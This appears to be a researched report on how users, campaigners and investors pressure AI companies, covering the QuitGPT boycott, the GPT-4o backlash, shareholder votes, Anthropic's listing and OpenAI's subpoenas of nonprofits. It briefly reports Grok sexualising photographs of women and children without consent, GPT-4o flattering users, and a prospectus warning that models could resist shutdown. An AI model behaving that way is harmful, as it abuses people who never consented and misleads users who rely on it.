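A chatbot's users have less say over the company than its researchers do, but there are far more of them and they can leave in minutes. In a boycott, organisers ask people to leave and tell the company what would end the campaign. Users can also revolt without organisers, usually because a company has taken away something they liked. Campaigners can also press Apple and Google directly, since the two companies distribute most chatbot phone apps through their app stores and could remove one overnight. The people involved in these campaigns and revolts want different things, though reporters often describe them as a single backlash against AI.

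### QuitGPT

The QuitGPT boycott of ChatGPT began in January 2026 over political donations, weeks before OpenAI's Pentagon deal. Public records had shown that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife each gave $12.5 million to MAGA Inc., a political fund that supports Donald Trump, according to TechRadar's *The 'QuitGPT' movement is targeting ChatGPT with a boycott*. A loose coalition of activists organised the boycott. They told Psst.org, a nonprofit that helps tech workers disclose information safely, that their first Instagram post got 20 million views (*Raving Against the Machine*).

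At first QuitGPT promised to stop promoting the boycott once OpenAI's executives committed to ending donations to Trump, Republicans and the technology industry's political fund. After the Pentagon deal, the organisers also demanded that OpenAI refuse to let its models be used for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous weapons. They said they would need to verify any such commitment before calling off the boycott.

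These demands gave OpenAI a way to end the campaign, but the one about donations concerned the executives' own money, which a company doesn't normally control. In February QuitGPT told supporters that they could push OpenAI "over the edge" and make an example of ChatGPT, which gave the company less reason to bargain.

The number of participants grew quickly, and the organisers broadened what they counted. At first they counted about 17,000 people who had pledged on the website that they had cancelled or would cancel their subscriptions. By mid-February they were counting anyone who had joined on the website or shared the campaign on social media. They claimed 1.5 million participants just after the Pentagon deal and 2.5 million within days. The 2.5 million covered people who had cancelled, pledged to stop using the app or shared news of the boycott, according to Fox 4's *Boycott movement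 against ChatGPT grows amid OpenAI's Pentagon deal*.

By June the organisers claimed four million. Tom's Guide's *A growing youth movement wants people to delete ChatGPT* quotes their explanation that they based the total on signatures, share counts and "credible app usage data". The total was therefore an estimate and may have included people who deleted the app without having heard of QuitGPT. Someone who signed on the website and shared a post could presumably have been counted twice.

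Some news outlets reported participants in the QuitGPT boycott as people who had left ChatGPT. NDTV's *Over 2.5 Million Users Boycott ChatGPT* reported that 2.5 million users had left, and MediaPost's *#QuitGPT Is A Real Protest* reported that 1.5 million had cancelled paid subscriptions. The organisers were claiming 4.5 million participants when they told Psst.org that they estimated just over 200,000 cancellations. Psst.org had not verified either of the organisers' figures.

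### What happened to the apps

Sensor Tower, which estimates app use, offers a better measure of the initial surge. Lee (2026), in *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War*, reports that American uninstalls of ChatGPT rose by 295% on Saturday 28 February, to nearly four times the previous day's number. New downloads fell by 13% that day and 5% the next. One-star reviews of ChatGPT rose by 775%. Claude, whose maker Anthropic had just refused the Pentagon's terms, rose to first place in Apple's American app store, from 124th a month earlier.

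Sensor Tower did not publish the number of uninstalls, so readers cannot convert the 295% figure into a number of people. ChatGPT had only 2% fewer daily American users than the week before, although visits to its website were down 17%. Deleting the app doesn't cancel a subscription, so some people who uninstalled ChatGPT may have kept paying for it.

The reaction lasted longer than the first weekend. *State of AI 2026*, also from Sensor Tower, found that uninstalls peaked at about 200% above their average in the week of 9 to 15 March (Huang, 2026). OpenAI had renegotiated its contract by then, so the new wording didn't immediately stop people leaving. Futurism reported that uninstalls in April were still 132% higher than a year earlier, though ChatGPT also had many more users by then.

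Claude had more daily downloads than ChatGPT only from 1 to 5 March. By August its American downloads were 57% below their March high, but it had kept much of what it gained. It had 14.4% of daily chatbot app users in the United States, up from 1.3% in December 2025, according to *GenAI Chatbots* (2026), a monthly analysis by Apptopia, another app-tracking company.

The boycott can't explain all of ChatGPT's decline in America. Its share of daily users fell to 38.7% in March, but that was the fourth monthly fall in a row, and the share had been almost 52% six months earlier (Apptopia's *Gen AI Chatbots* (2026)). Google's Gemini had been gaining users since before QuitGPT existed. Huang may be right that many people who uninstalled ChatGPT switched to Claude, but many others evidently added Claude without leaving ChatGPT. Apptopia found that 65.8% of Claude's American users in May were also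 using ChatGPT, up from 58.3% in January.

OpenAI had more than 900 million weekly users when the boycott surged, and it gave the same figure on 31 March. A loss of 2.5 million would be less than 0.3% of that, too small to show in a rounded number. In May, ChatGPT became the fastest mobile app to reach a billion monthly users, by Sensor Tower's estimate. Going into the autumn, it was still the most used chatbot app in the United States. Daily use of American chatbot apps had fallen for three months in a row, but most of ChatGPT's competitors, including Claude, were affected too.

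### The boycott in dollars

The Algorithmic Bridge's *How Many People Does It Take to Kill a ChatGPT?* covers how many people would have to quit ChatGPT to visibly reduce OpenAI's revenue. On 31 March, OpenAI (2026) said it had revenue of $2 billion a month and more than 50 million subscribers. The revenue figure is consistent with The Information's *OpenAI Generated Nearly $6 Billion in Revenue in First Quarter* (2026). The standard subscription costs about $20 a month.

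| Assumption | People who stop paying | Lost each month | Share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of the first 1.5 million claimed had paid and cancelled | 1.5 million | $30 million | 1.5% |
| All 2.5 million had paid and cancelled | 2.5 million | $50 million | 2.5% |
| The 2.5 million paid at the same rate as other users, and all who paid cancelled | 140,000 | $2.8 million | 0.14% |
| The organisers' own estimate of cancellations | 200,000 | $4 million | 0.2% |

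The first two rows are far too high because only about 5.6% of ChatGPT's weekly users are subscribers, the rate used for the third row. If the same rate applied to the 4.5 million participants the organisers later claimed, about 250,000 of them would have been subscribers. The organisers' estimate of 200,000 cancellations is therefore possible, but only if about 80% of those subscribers cancelled. That estimate also doesn't account for people who would have cancelled anyway or who later came back.

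OpenAI was also growing fast enough to hide a much larger loss. Its revenue had risen from $1 billion a quarter at the end of 2024 to $2 billion a month, with monthly revenue growing by an average of about $110 million each month. Losing the whole $50 million in the second row would have canceled about two weeks of that growth.

The organisers told Psst.org that the cancellations had also cut OpenAI's "market cap" by $1.5 billion. OpenAI isn't listed, so it has no market capitalisation. They may have multiplied the lost revenue by the ratio of OpenAI's valuation to its sales. By that method, at the $852 billion valuation that investors accepted in March, cancellations worth $48 million a year would come to about $1.7 billion. This is an estimate of what the subscriptions might have been worth to investors, and it doesn't mean that anyone lowered the company's valuation.

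It is harder for people who use ChatGPT for free to know whether leaving would hurt OpenAI. A free user commenting on *Bregman makes a strong case for boycotting Chat GPT*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, pointed out that leaving would save OpenAI the cost of answering their questions, though it might also shake investors' confidence. Free users now bring in a little money through advertising. By the end of March, OpenAI's first advertisements were bringing in more than $100 million a year, or about 12 cents for each weekly user who doesn't pay. A free user's departure probably still affects OpenAI more by adding to the number of departures reported in the news than by reducing its income.

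Institutions may be a more valuable target for the organisers than individual subscribers. One person at the University of Edinburgh collected 500 signatures urging the university to cancel a contract that they said was worth over a million dollars a year. It would take about 4,200 individual subscribers to pay a million dollars a year.

### The return of GPT-4o

OpenAI's users had won a much quicker victory six months before the Pentagon deal, without organising. On 7 August 2025 the company released GPT-5 and removed its older models from ChatGPT, including GPT-4o, which had been the standard model for more than a year. Thousands of people complained online. Some had built their work around GPT-4o, while others described losing a friend and found GPT-5 cold by comparison.

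Altman promised the next day that paying customers could have GPT-4o back. Within a week it was available to all of them by default, and he had admitted that withdrawing it so suddenly was a mistake. He also promised plenty of notice before OpenAI retired it.

The users who won GPT-4o's return wanted a model that many safety advocates thought dangerous. In April 2025 OpenAI had to withdraw an update to GPT-4o because it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. Adam Raine had used GPT-4o before his death, and his parents sued OpenAI a few weeks after it restored the model. The warmth that users missed was close to the quality that families blamed for drawing vulnerable people in, so users and bereaved parents were pressing the company in opposite directions.

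In late January 2026 OpenAI announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February, saying that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. Given the size of ChatGPT's audience, that could be hundreds of thousands of people, and many protested again. This time OpenAI went ahead with the removal. By then it had added settings that let users make newer models friendlier, which probably satisfied some of the original complainers and made the rest easier to ignore.

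### Grok and the app stores

In late December 2025, users of X, the social network that Elon Musk's xAI then owned, began asking its chatbot Grok to alter photographs of women to show them in bikinis or wearing less. Grok posted the results publicly under the women's own pictures. Some of the images showed children. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok had made about three million sexualised images in eleven days.

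On 9 January 2026 xAI limited image-making by Grok on X to paying subscribers. Critics saw this as selling the abuse. The same day three Democratic senators, Ron Wyden, Ed Markey and Ben Ray Luján, asked Apple and Google to remove X and Grok from their app stores, whose rules forbid this kind of material. The senators pointed out that both companies had recently acted quickly when the Trump administration objected to apps for reporting immigration raids. A coalition of 28 advocacy groups made the same request on 14 January.

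Apple and Google left both apps in their stores, and neither said publicly at the time whether it had pressed xAI in private. They had reasons to hesitate. Google makes a rival chatbot. Musk's companies had sued Apple in August 2025, accusing it of favouring ChatGPT in its app store, so removing Grok would have given Musk a new complaint. Removal would also have been a crude penalty, because it would have affected everyone who used X for anything else, while people who already had the apps could have kept using them.

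On 14 January X announced that Grok's account would no longer edit pictures of real people into revealing clothing for any user, including paying users. By then Indonesia and Malaysia had blocked Grok, and Britain's communications regulator and California's attorney general had opened investigations. The advocates' letters to the app stores added to this pressure, but governments were also threatening penalties that xAI could expect them to impose.

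The change was only partly effective. In early February, Reuters reporters found that Grok's public account had stopped producing the flood of images that had made headlines, but that the chatbot still sexualised photographs in most of their tests, even after they told it that the person had not consented.

Grok's users don't seem to have abandoned it over the January outcry. Its share of daily American chatbot users roughly doubled between September 2025 and February 2026, according to Apptopia, and its downloads rose in January. The women in the photographs were often not Grok customers, so they could not protest by cancelling a subscription.

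### When users can move a company

*Quit ChatGPT* (The Guardian, 2026) argued that the great boycotts succeeded because anyone could easily switch to another brand of coffee or beer. A MediaPost commentator replied that most consumers neither understand what they are buying from an AI company nor know where else to go. The Pentagon deal made it much easier to explain the grievance and to name an alternative. Anthropic, a rival with a similar product, had just refused the Pentagon, and its chatbot Claude had recently added a way to import what another chatbot remembered about its user. Before the deal, the donation had brought in 17,000 pledges.

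A company also needs a way to respond to pressure without losing too much. OpenAI could restore an old model for paying customers at modest expense and reword its Pentagon contract without losing the deal. When Psst.org asked what QuitGPT had achieved, the organisers mentioned the cancellations, their rally, several resignations and Altman's admission to staff that he had handled the deal badly. They did not mention any promise to stop political donations, their original demand.

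In *The Case for Boycotting Generative AI*, published in September, cognitive scientist and longtime industry critic Gary Marcus (2026) calls for a boycott, arguing that the leading developers are knowingly doing something irreversible and dangerous without the public's consent. His grievance is at least as serious as QuitGPT's, but his boycott would be much harder to join. Participants would have to give up a tool that their colleagues and competitors still use, rather than switch from ChatGPT to Claude. Apptopia's analyst suspected in September that many Americans who dislike AI keep using it for fear of falling behind.

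Users may oppose a slowdown, which is what safety campaigners want most. Customers of ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Gemini have filed a class action claiming that the developers' agreement to slow down breaks antitrust law and makes their subscriptions worth less, according to Finance.ua's *Користувачі ChatGPT, Claude, Grok та Gemini подали позов проти розробників ШІ*. They say the agreement took effect in July 2026, when the leading developers signed a joint statement about the competitive pressure against slowing down alone. The plaintiffs accept that safety may require a pause, and their lawyer objects to private companies arranging one among themselves. Their claim for lost value, however, assumes that paying users are entitled to better models as fast as competition can produce them.

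## Appeals to investors and shareholders

Dissatisfied users can only take their business elsewhere, but shareholders can ask a company's other owners to vote on what it does. Of the five main targets, only OpenAI is still private.

### How a shareholder proposal works

A shareholder proposal is a resolution of up to 500 words that investors vote on at a company's annual meeting. A federal rule, Rule 14a-8, requires the company to print it in the voting materials it sends to all shareholders, which saves the sponsor the cost of a mailing. To qualify, a sponsor must have held at least $2,000 of the company's stock for three years, $15,000 for two years or $25,000 for one year.

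Companies can leave out a shareholder proposal for any of 13 reasons but must justify doing so, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *In A Historic Change, SEC Proposes To Rescind Rule 14a-8* (2026). One common reason is that the proposal interferes with ordinary business, such as the choice of suppliers. Companies used to ask the staff of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) for a no-action letter. In this letter, the staff confirmed that they would not recommend enforcement if the company left out the proposal, according to Morgan Lewis' *SEC Division of Corporation Finance Announces Major Changes to Rule 14a-8* (2025).

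Shareholder proposals are not legally binding, but companies can feel pressure to take them seriously (Attanayake, 2026, *SEC Move Would Make it Harder for Shareholders to Push Companies*). Directors need shareholders' votes to stay on the board, so a large minority vote for a proposal can worry them. Sponsors can also offer to withdraw a proposal in return for a concession. According to Mondaq's *SEC Proposes Rescinding The Federal Shareholder Proposal Rule*, the SEC regards this bargaining power as a flaw in the rule.

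Sponsors can resubmit a defeated shareholder proposal if it won at least 5% support after one vote, 15% after two or 25% after three or more.

### The SEC's retreat

In February 2025 SEC staff made it easier for companies to exclude shareholder proposals about social issues. That November the staff announced that they would not rule on most exclusion requests for the season ending in September 2026 (Goldberg, Hooper and colleagues, *SEC Staff Narrows Review of Rule 14a-8 No-Action Requests*, 2025). Companies still had to give their reasons for excluding a proposal 80 days before filing their voting materials (BCLP, *SEC Announces It Will Not Review Most 14a-8 Shareholder Proposal No-Action Letters*, 2025). In August 2026 the staff stopped answering requests altogether (National Law Review, *SEC Proposes to Rescind Shareholder Proposal Rule and Modernize Proxy Solicitation*).

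The change mattered most at Amazon. In 2025 the company tried to exclude twelve proposals. SEC staff agreed on five, sponsors withdrew three, and shareholders voted on the other four. In 2026 Amazon tried to exclude seven, and shareholders voted on none of them, according to *A Look at 2026 Big Tech Shareholder Proposals* (2026) by Glass Lewis, a firm that advises investors on how to vote. Amazon has also kept off its ballot a proposal for a report on whether its AI sales matched its own Responsible AI Approach, according to PRI's *Report on the alignment of sale and deployment of artificial intelligence*. That proposal was similar to The Midas Project's work.

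On 16 September 2026 the SEC proposed abolishing Rule 14a-8. Its fact sheet, *Rescission of Rule 14a-8 and Amendments to Rule 14a-4(c)* (2026), argues that the rule exceeds the SEC's legal authority and that state law and companies' own governing documents should govern shareholder proposals. A&O Shearman's *Filling The Void* (2026) calls this rationale "startling" because, if true, it has presumably been true for many decades. Public comment closed on 20 November. Approval seems likely because Republican presidents appointed all the current commissioners, according to BCLP's *SEC Proposes To Rescind Rule 14a-8 And Streamline Proxy Solicitation Procedural Requirements* (2026), but opponents may challenge the repeal in court.

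Without the rule, many sponsors would have to send out their own voting materials, which costs far more. States could also set higher thresholds. Texas, where SpaceX is based, already lets companies limit proposals to holders of $1 million of stock or 3% of the votes. Shareholders could still vote against directors, whose elections don't depend on the rule.

### Votes on AI in 2025 and 2026

Shareholders of Alphabet, Amazon and Meta voted on more AI proposals in 2026 than in any earlier year. But average support fell from 21.4% in 2024 to 9.8% in 2025 and 7.6% in 2026, according to Glass Lewis.

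The table gives vote results for proposals whose sponsor is known. The figures come mainly from *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* (2026), Meta's *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026) and the records of PRI, an investor network. Sources treat abstentions differently, which changes the percentages slightly.

| Company and subject | Sponsor | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet: risks from the data used to train AI | National Legal and Policy Center | 12.3% | 12.2% |
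| Alphabet: human rights effects of AI-driven advertising | Shareholder Association for Research & Education (SHARE) | 14.3% | No vote |
| Alphabet: misinformation generated by AI | Vancity Investment Management | No vote | 9.3% |
| Alphabet: climate goals and data centres' power use | Trillium | 8.2% | 7.3% |
| Alphabet: board oversight of AI | SHARE, for a Canadian church pension plan | No vote | 3.7% |
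| Alphabet: water use in AI development | Inspire Investing | No vote | 1.5% |
| Meta: risks from the data used to train AI | National Legal and Policy Center | 9.9% | 10.2% |

In 2026, Meta's shareholders also gave 6.6% of their votes to a proposal on data protection in its chatbots. Support at the three companies that year was highest at Amazon, where 18.4% of votes backed a proposal for a report on how data centres and AI would affect its climate targets, down from 20.1% in 2025. Another proposal there, for an AI advisory council of workers, won 0.001%. Microsoft, where no founder has extra votes, holds its meeting in December, and in 2024 about 36% of votes there supported the National Legal and Policy Center's proposal on AI training data.

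The most popular AI proposal at Alphabet and Meta in 2026 came from the National Legal and Policy Center, a conservative advocacy group. Either company could now exclude it from the 2027 ballot, because the rule on resubmitted proposals sets a 15% support threshold after two votes. *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* treats the proposal as having enough support to return, but it applies that threshold only after three years.

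Sponsors can claim at most a small success on board oversight. Alphabet created a Risk and Compliance Committee in October 2025 and cited it when opposing SHARE's proposal. *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* treats this as an example of a proposal influencing the company before the vote. But sponsors usually file proposals late in the year before a meeting, so the committee may predate the proposal.

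None of the proposals in the table asked a company to publish its tests for dangerous capabilities, follow its frontier safety policy or delay a model. AI safety groups don't appear to have sponsored any of them. A request for an annual report on compliance with Google's safety framework would be easy to file and, under the bargaining rule, easy for Google to grant. It would also raise the issue with large investors who may never have considered it.

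### Removing the founder's votes

Zuckerberg's shares carried about 3.42 billion of the 5.18 billion votes present at Meta's meeting in May 2026, so no proposal he opposed could pass. *Meta AGM Results*, a blog post, estimates how other shareholders voted by assuming that he cast all his votes against each proposal. The calculation for the proposal on AI training data is as follows.

- All votes: 0.504 billion for and 4.447 billion against. Support is 0.504 ÷ (0.504 + 4.447) = 10.2%.
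- Without Zuckerberg: 4.447 − 3.419 leaves 1.028 billion against. Support is 0.504 ÷ (0.504 + 1.028) = 32.9%.

The proposal would still have lost by two to one. Excluding all of Alphabet's ten-vote shares by the same method raises support for the equivalent proposal there from 12.2% to 37.6%. The adjusted results for both companies are estimates, because neither publishes votes by share class.

Outside investors gave much more support to proposals to reduce the founders' control than to the AI proposals. Without Zuckerberg's votes, support at Meta for giving every share one vote rises from 26.5% to 85.2%. At Alphabet it rises from 31.1% to 95.9%. Founder control therefore stops outside investors from changing how these companies are governed, but the AI proposals would have failed without it because most outside investors also opposed them. Glass Lewis suggests that investors are reluctant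 to override a board unless the sponsor has identified a clear problem and a sensible solution.

### Investors in private developers

A private company has no public shareholder vote, so campaigners can only try to persuade its investors one at a time. OpenAI's investors include Microsoft and SoftBank, and none of the large ones appears to have publicly made its funding conditional on safety. SoftBank's best-known condition was that OpenAI restructure, and the plan at the time would have ended the nonprofit's control.

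Before Anthropic listed, its backers included Amazon and Google, which also sell it computing power. Anthropic has agreed to spend at least $110 billion with Amazon by 2036, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*. If Anthropic slowed down, Amazon might lose money as both an investor and a supplier, so it would be unlikely to support a campaign to delay new models.

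Some investors care about AI risk. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021 and helped found the Future of Life Institute. In 2023 he signed the institute's letter calling for a six-month pause on training the most powerful models, but no leading developer paused. Early investors can also lose influence as a company raises more money from people with other priorities. AI safety groups don't seem to have organised investors on any scale, perhaps because the most important developers were private until 2026 or under their founders' control.

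### Anthropic goes public

Anthropic published its prospectus, which describes the company to potential shareholders, on 26 October 2026. It sold 980 million shares at $83 each, raising $81.3 billion, and began trading on 19 November. The price was above the expected range of $70 to $78 (Moran, 2026, *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street*). The shares opened at $111.50 and closed at just over $97 (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*).

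One week before trading began, the four nonprofits asked a court to stop Anthropic and its rivals from developing new models. They may have chosen the date for reasons unrelated to the share sale, and campaigners don't appear to have appealed separately to people buying the shares. Anthropic's shares sold for more than the company had forecast, which is some evidence against the theory that bad publicity hurts a company most just before a share sale. One case can't refute that theory, and the price might have been even higher without the suit, but investors evidently did not consider a court-ordered freeze likely.

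### What the listing gives outsiders

Anthropic now has to tell the public much more about itself. Its 335-page prospectus includes 93 pages on risks, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. The company warns that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and that models could resist shutdown. It also says that it uses judgement to decide whether a model is safe to release and cannot guarantee that its safeguards will be adequate, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*.

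Companies write such warnings partly to protect themselves. Investors who bought shares in the offering can sue if the prospectus misstated or omitted something important, even if the company didn't intend to mislead them. A company is harder to sue over a danger it warned about. But a warning can mislead if it describes something that has already happened as only a possibility. In 2021 a federal appeals court let investors sue Alphabet because it had reported no material change in its risks after discovering a flaw that exposed users' data. Alphabet later settled for $350 million. A developer that hides a serious safety failure therefore risks having to pay its shareholders a large sum, though the public would get no compensation from the suit. The shareholders would have to prove that the developer misled them about something important and that they lost money as a result. In suits over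 reports published after listing, they would usually also have to prove that it misled them knowingly or recklessly.

Campaigners can also compare the prospectus with executives' speeches. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that Anthropic will not slow frontier AI development on its own and that the prospectus understates both the danger and the company's willingness to bear costs for safety. On the day of the listing, Amodei promised to take "as long as is necessary" to be confident that the company's systems were safe. That promise is compatible with Mowshowitz's first conclusion if Anthropic would delay an unsafe model of its own but not slow down just to give the industry more time. Investors could cite the promise in a lawsuit if the company knowingly broke it, although courts often find that no reasonable investor would rely on vague assurances.

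Shareholders have little power over Anthropic. It set aside up to 20% of the offering for individual investors, according to *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO* (Revell, 2026). Someone who bought $25,000 of shares at the offer price, about 300 shares, could file a proposal from November 2027 if the federal rule still existed, but the founders could vote it down. According to Mowshowitz, the founders can also overrule the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects most of the directors, if employees side with them. The trust would take control once enough founders had left, but he thinks it looks like a body for good corporate governance, not AI safety. Campaigners who hope that the trust will stop a dangerous model may find that it has neither the power nor the expertise to do so.

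### Whether listing ties a company to growth

The opposing view is that outside shareholders will push the company to grow faster. Anthropic's revenue was $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026, about half of it in the third quarter. At the offer price, investors valued the company at around $1.5 trillion, roughly 22 times its annualized third-quarter revenue. That price makes sense only if revenue keeps growing quickly, and delaying a model could hurt the next quarter's results. Employees also own shares, so a fall in the share price would hurt the people who might otherwise argue for a delay.

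The founders' votes protect Anthropic from impatient investors as well as from campaigners. An activist fund, which buys shares to demand changes from management, could not replace Anthropic's directors against the founders' wishes. It would have to rely on persuasion or embarrassment, as campaigners do.

Anthropic's spending commitments probably constrain it more than its shareholders do. Mowshowitz says the company had $131 billion on hand before the listing, which brought in about $79 billion more. Together these would cover the $69.8 billion due within a year about three times over, even with no revenue, so the company could afford to delay a model for some months. It could not meet all $895 billion of its commitments without growing or raising more money, and it had agreed to most of them before it went public. On this evidence, the listing adds to existing pressure to grow, but the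 cash gives Anthropic's leaders more freedom to resist that pressure if they choose to.

### OpenAI's turn

OpenAI hopes to be ready to list in 2027, and listing would require some disclosures that its critics have failed to obtain. A prospectus must describe significant transactions between a company and its directors or executives. That should cover OpenAI's dealings with companies in which Altman holds shares, including some in which his stake came to light through Musk's suit. The prospectus would also have to explain which powers over the business the nonprofit keeps. EyesOnOpenAI wants an independent valuation of the nonprofit's assets before the share sale, and California could enforce such a demand more easily while OpenAI still needs investors' confidence.

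Outsiders may get less from OpenAI's listing than they did from Anthropic's. SEC chairman Paul Atkins wants companies to disclose only what is financially important to investors, and wants to protect them from lawsuits he considers frivolous, according to A&O Shearman's *The SEC's Public Company Agenda* (2026). The law firm expects some final rules in early 2027 but doubts that all of them would survive a change of president. If OpenAI lists under the new rules, it might not have to disclose as much about its safety record, and its shareholders might find it harder to sue over what it leaves out.

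## How AI companies respond to their critics

A company facing a campaign can ignore it, concede, make a symbolic change, absorb its critics or retaliate against them. OpenAI did at least three of these in the 2025 dispute over its restructuring, when it accepted conditions from two attorneys general, set up a fund for nonprofits, and sent legal demands to groups campaigning against the restructuring.

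Companies like to present any change as proof that they listen, so campaigners need a way to tell whether a change is a real concession. A good test is whether the company gave up a power or accepted a burden it had been avoiding.

| Response | How to recognise it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore | The company changes nothing and does nothing to its critics | Cognition did not reply to The Midas Project |
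| Concede | It gives up a power or bears a cost it had been avoiding | Microsoft cut off some services to a unit of Israel's defence ministry |
| Symbolic change | It changes its wording or procedures but keeps the power and the money | OpenAI promised a mostly independent board, which itself decides who counts as independent |
| Absorb | It gives critics money, a job or a hearing, or repeats their language, without giving them power over the decision at issue | OpenAI set up a $50 million fund for nonprofits |
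| Retaliate | It imposes a cost on its critics | OpenAI subpoenaed at least seven nonprofits |

Some of OpenAI's concessions have been real but small. In 2024 it released former staff from their exit agreements, giving up a power it said it had never used. Its October 2025 agreements included both real concessions and symbolic changes. The attorneys general can now hire experts at OpenAI's expense when the company proposes to narrow the nonprofit's rights, which is a new but modest cost. The promise about independent directors required much less of OpenAI. Not For Private Gain raised the concern that the company already counted as independent some directors who had ties to it through other organisations.

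### Absorbing critics

In April 2025, the same month critics published both petitions against the restructuring, OpenAI appointed a commission to advise its nonprofit on philanthropy. Its members included people OpenAI's critics would respect, such as Dolores Huerta, who co-founded the farm workers' union, and Robert Ross, the former head of the California Endowment. That foundation exists because Blue Cross of California, a nonprofit health insurer, became a for-profit company in the 1990s, and the EyesOnOpenAI coalition wanted Bonta to follow such precedents.

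The commission could advise on how the nonprofit should spend its money but had no say over how much the nonprofit should receive or whether it should keep control of the business, which were the questions the petitioners had raised. The commission reported in July, and OpenAI announced the $50 million fund the same month. In December OpenAI's foundation awarded $40.5 million from the fund to 208 nonprofits, an average of about $195,000, and let them spend it as they liked.

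The grants helped the charities that received them, but the campaign got nothing it had asked for. A $195,000 grant can pay for two or three employees at a small charity, and recipients remained free to criticise OpenAI, whose nonprofit had given away little before. The fund was worth about 0.04% of the nonprofit's $130 billion stake, however, and did not change who controlled the company. It also accepted applications while the attorneys general were still deciding, when charities hoping for a grant had a reason to keep quiet.

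A company can also hire its critics. Google recruited Timnit Gebru in 2018, after she had co-written a study showing that commercial facial analysis software made far more mistakes with darker-skinned women. She co-led its AI ethics research team until December 2020, when she lost her job in a dispute with managers who wanted her to withdraw a paper on the dangers of large language models or take her name off it. Google described her departure as a resignation. Hired critics may improve much work that outsiders never see, but Gebru could not overrule her managers, and they could end her employment. Paul Christiano has a stronger position on the board of OpenAI's nonprofit, because directors have votes and no manager can dismiss them.

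The easiest way for a company to co-opt its critics is to adopt their language. In April 2026, after a man threw a Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO Sam Altman's house, Altman wrote that "the fear and anxiety about AI is justified" and that the democratic process must remain more powerful than companies. Platformer's *Sam Altman’s second thoughts* condemned the attack but pointed out that OpenAI had lobbied against an earlier California safety bill, SB 1047, and tried to weaken the European Union's AI Act. OpenAI had also backed an Illinois bill that would protect developers from some lawsuits over serious harm if they published safety reports.

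While legislators were negotiating SB 53, OpenAI asked California's governor to treat developers as compliant if they had signed a safety agreement with a federal agency or joined the EU's code of practice. After the governor signed the bill, OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, said the company had "worked to improve" it.

AI companies' public responses to criticism have some value, because campaigners and officials can quote them back at the company. Specific statements are more useful. Altman's remark that fear is justified did not commit OpenAI to anything. But because he had promised to give outside evaluators employee-level access, reporters could notice when the company offered less.

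### The 2025 subpoenas

OpenAI sent its subpoenas between August and October 2025 as part of its defence against Musk's suit. That August, a judge ruled that Musk must face OpenAI's counterclaims over his press statements, social media posts and legal claims (Malay Mail, 2025). A company in a lawsuit can demand relevant documents from outsiders, so OpenAI had grounds to ask whether Musk was behind the groups criticising it.

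The known recipients of OpenAI's subpoenas were The Midas Project, Encode, the San Francisco Foundation, the Future of Life Institute, the campaign group Ekō, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, and the Coalition for AI Nonprofit Integrity. OpenAI also served some people individually. A process server came to the Oklahoma home of Tyler Johnston, The Midas Project's only employee, and a sheriff's deputy served Nathan Calvin, Encode's general counsel, during dinner.

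OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, later published the demands on Encode, which Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI #15*, reproduces in full. Six of the nine concerned Musk, his associates or his bid for OpenAI, although some of these also covered Meta and the Future of Life Institute. The other three went much further:

- the identity of every funder, with the amount and date of each contribution
- all documents and communications about OpenAI's governance and any change to it
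- all documents and communications about SB 53 or its effect on OpenAI

OpenAI made the last demand while California was still debating the bill. *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI* (Field, 2025) reports that OpenAI also asked Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology about SB 1047 and about a bill that might have blocked the restructuring.

Kwon defended the subpoenas by saying that Encode had filed an amicus brief (an outsider's written argument to a court) supporting Musk and had not fully disclosed its funding. He said it was odd for a safety organisation to side with Musk. He also said that subpoenas were routine, that lawyers normally ask for "all" documents and then negotiate, and that a group with nothing relevant could say so. He added that the other groups had backed Musk's opposition to the restructuring.

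Parts of this defence are reasonable. Musk was a rival who had tried to buy the company, and he had given the Future of Life Institute $10 million in 2015. But Michael Page, a former litigator and OpenAI employee who had worked with *Not for Private Gain*, replied that Encode's brief already included information about its funding, and that The Midas Project, Ekō and Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology had filed nothing in the case. These groups had all campaigned against the restructuring and publicly criticised Musk. Page had taken a side in the dispute, but anyone can check these points. The San Francisco Foundation said it had told OpenAI's representatives in person, months earlier, that it had no relationship with Musk.

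Timothy Lee, a journalist who had covered such disputes for 20 years, had never heard of a company behaving this way. He thought OpenAI might have hired aggressive lawyers and failed to supervise them. That is plausible, but Kwon did not use it as an excuse. When reporters exposed OpenAI's exit agreements, the company backed down within about a week, but this time it defended its actions.

The subpoenas burdened small groups, even those that handed over little. Encode had three full-time employees and found lawyers who worked for free. Calvin thought this saved it thousands or tens of thousands of dollars. Johnston tried to buy legal insurance, but every insurer turned him down, at least one because of the dispute. Full compliance would also have exposed former OpenAI employees who had spoken to him in confidence. James Grimmelmann, a law professor at Cornell, said OpenAI could have shown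 good faith by offering to pay the groups' legal fees.

The matter ended without a ruling on whether OpenAI was entitled to the documents. *OpenAI Denied Discovery On Musk's Buy Offer, Meta's Role* (Koenig, 2025) reports that on 29 August 2025 a magistrate judge temporarily blocked further evidence-gathering about Musk's bid and any part Meta had played in it. The order did not directly concern the nonprofits, but it removed part of the reason for questioning them. The Future of Life Institute still received a subpoena five weeks later.

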